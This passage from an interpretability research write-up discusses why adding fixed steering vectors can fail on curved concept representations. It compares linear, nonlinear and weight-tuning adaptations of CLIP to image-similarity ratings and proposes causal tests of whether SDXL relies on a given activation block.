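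Adding a fixed vector is less suitable for changing a concept's value. On the circle of orientations, adding the vector for 90 degrees turns a curve at 10 degrees forwards to 50, but turns one at 170 degrees backwards to 130. It only strengthens a curve already at 90 degrees. Raval and colleagues note that linear steering has had the opposite of the intended effect on some inputs, and this is one way that could happen.

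Long straight moves across a curved region should also fail, as should straight moves between distant parts of a path that folds back on itself, as in Mountain Car. If concepts are convex regions, a straight path between two valid points should work at any length. Comparing straight and curved paths inside an SDXL block would therefore also help determine whether concept regions are convex or curved.

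### Linear and nonlinear changes to CLIP

*Kernel-Based Steering of CLIP with Vision-Language Model Preferences* (Ghiasvand, Ehsani Oskouie and colleagues, 2026) uses "steering" to mean retraining, so it does not directly compare these options. The researchers adapted CLIP, which represents images and text in one space, to judge the similarity of images by a chosen criterion. A larger model rated pairs of dog photographs on, for example, how similar their colour and lighting were, and the researchers trained CLIP to reproduce the ratings.

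They compared three ways of doing this: a linear map applied to CLIP's final image vectors, a small nonlinear network applied to the same vectors, and small adjustments to CLIP's weights. The scores are rank correlations with the larger model's ratings of new pairs.

| Criterion | Original CLIP | Linear map | Nonlinear network | Adjusted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and lighting | 0.34 | 0.49 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
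| Pose and viewpoint | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Coat texture | 0.19 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Background | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Average, including breed | 0.31 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.82 |

The linear map achieves about 60 percent of the average improvement from adjusting the weights. It does much better on texture and background than on lighting and pose. The nonlinear network starts from the same vectors, so its advantage can't come from extra information about the images. The vectors must therefore contain some information about lighting and pose in a form that the linear map could not use.

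This would be consistent with a curved representation but isn't specific evidence for one. The nonlinear network has more weights, and all the methods used the same learning rate, which may not have suited them equally. The linear map is also far more flexible than a single direction, because it can rescale and mix every direction in the space. The result therefore doesn't show whether moving in a straight line could change the lighting or pose that CLIP represents for a given image.

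The kernel in the title is a formula for the similarity of two image vectors, based on the cube of their dot product plus a constant. Training on breed ratings with this formula gave a score of 0.79, compared with 0.76 for ordinary cosine similarity. The cube changes what Ghiasvand and colleagues optimise during training, but it does not move an activation along a curve.

### Controlling a region and showing that the model uses it

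Even if better experiments confirmed that setting the pretzel block reliably changes a pretzel's shape, they would show that later layers respond to the block, but not that SDXL normally uses it to determine the shape. An intervention can impose values at places or stages of generation where the model would never produce them, and the later layers will still process those values.

The same caution applies to the blurred car. The decoder learned to draw from activations close to the fitted curve, so we would expect it to draw badly from activations elsewhere. The result is good evidence that control should stay close to natural activations, but it doesn't show that the network computes with the curve's coordinate, for instance by adding a distance along the curve when the car moves. Mountain Car has one advantage over SDXL here, because each new frame can reach the recurrent network only through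 the 64 numbers the researchers changed.

To test whether SDXL uses a block, researchers could first check whether the block's coordinates in ordinary runs predict a property of the finished image, such as how tightly a pretzel is twisted. They could then swap the block's contribution between two runs and see whether that property, and little else, changes with it. Finally, they could hold the block at its average value while generating many pretzels. If the block is the main source of variation in the twist, the twists should become more alike. If they stay just as varied, the model must be able to control the twist through other parts of its activations, even if setting this block can also change it.
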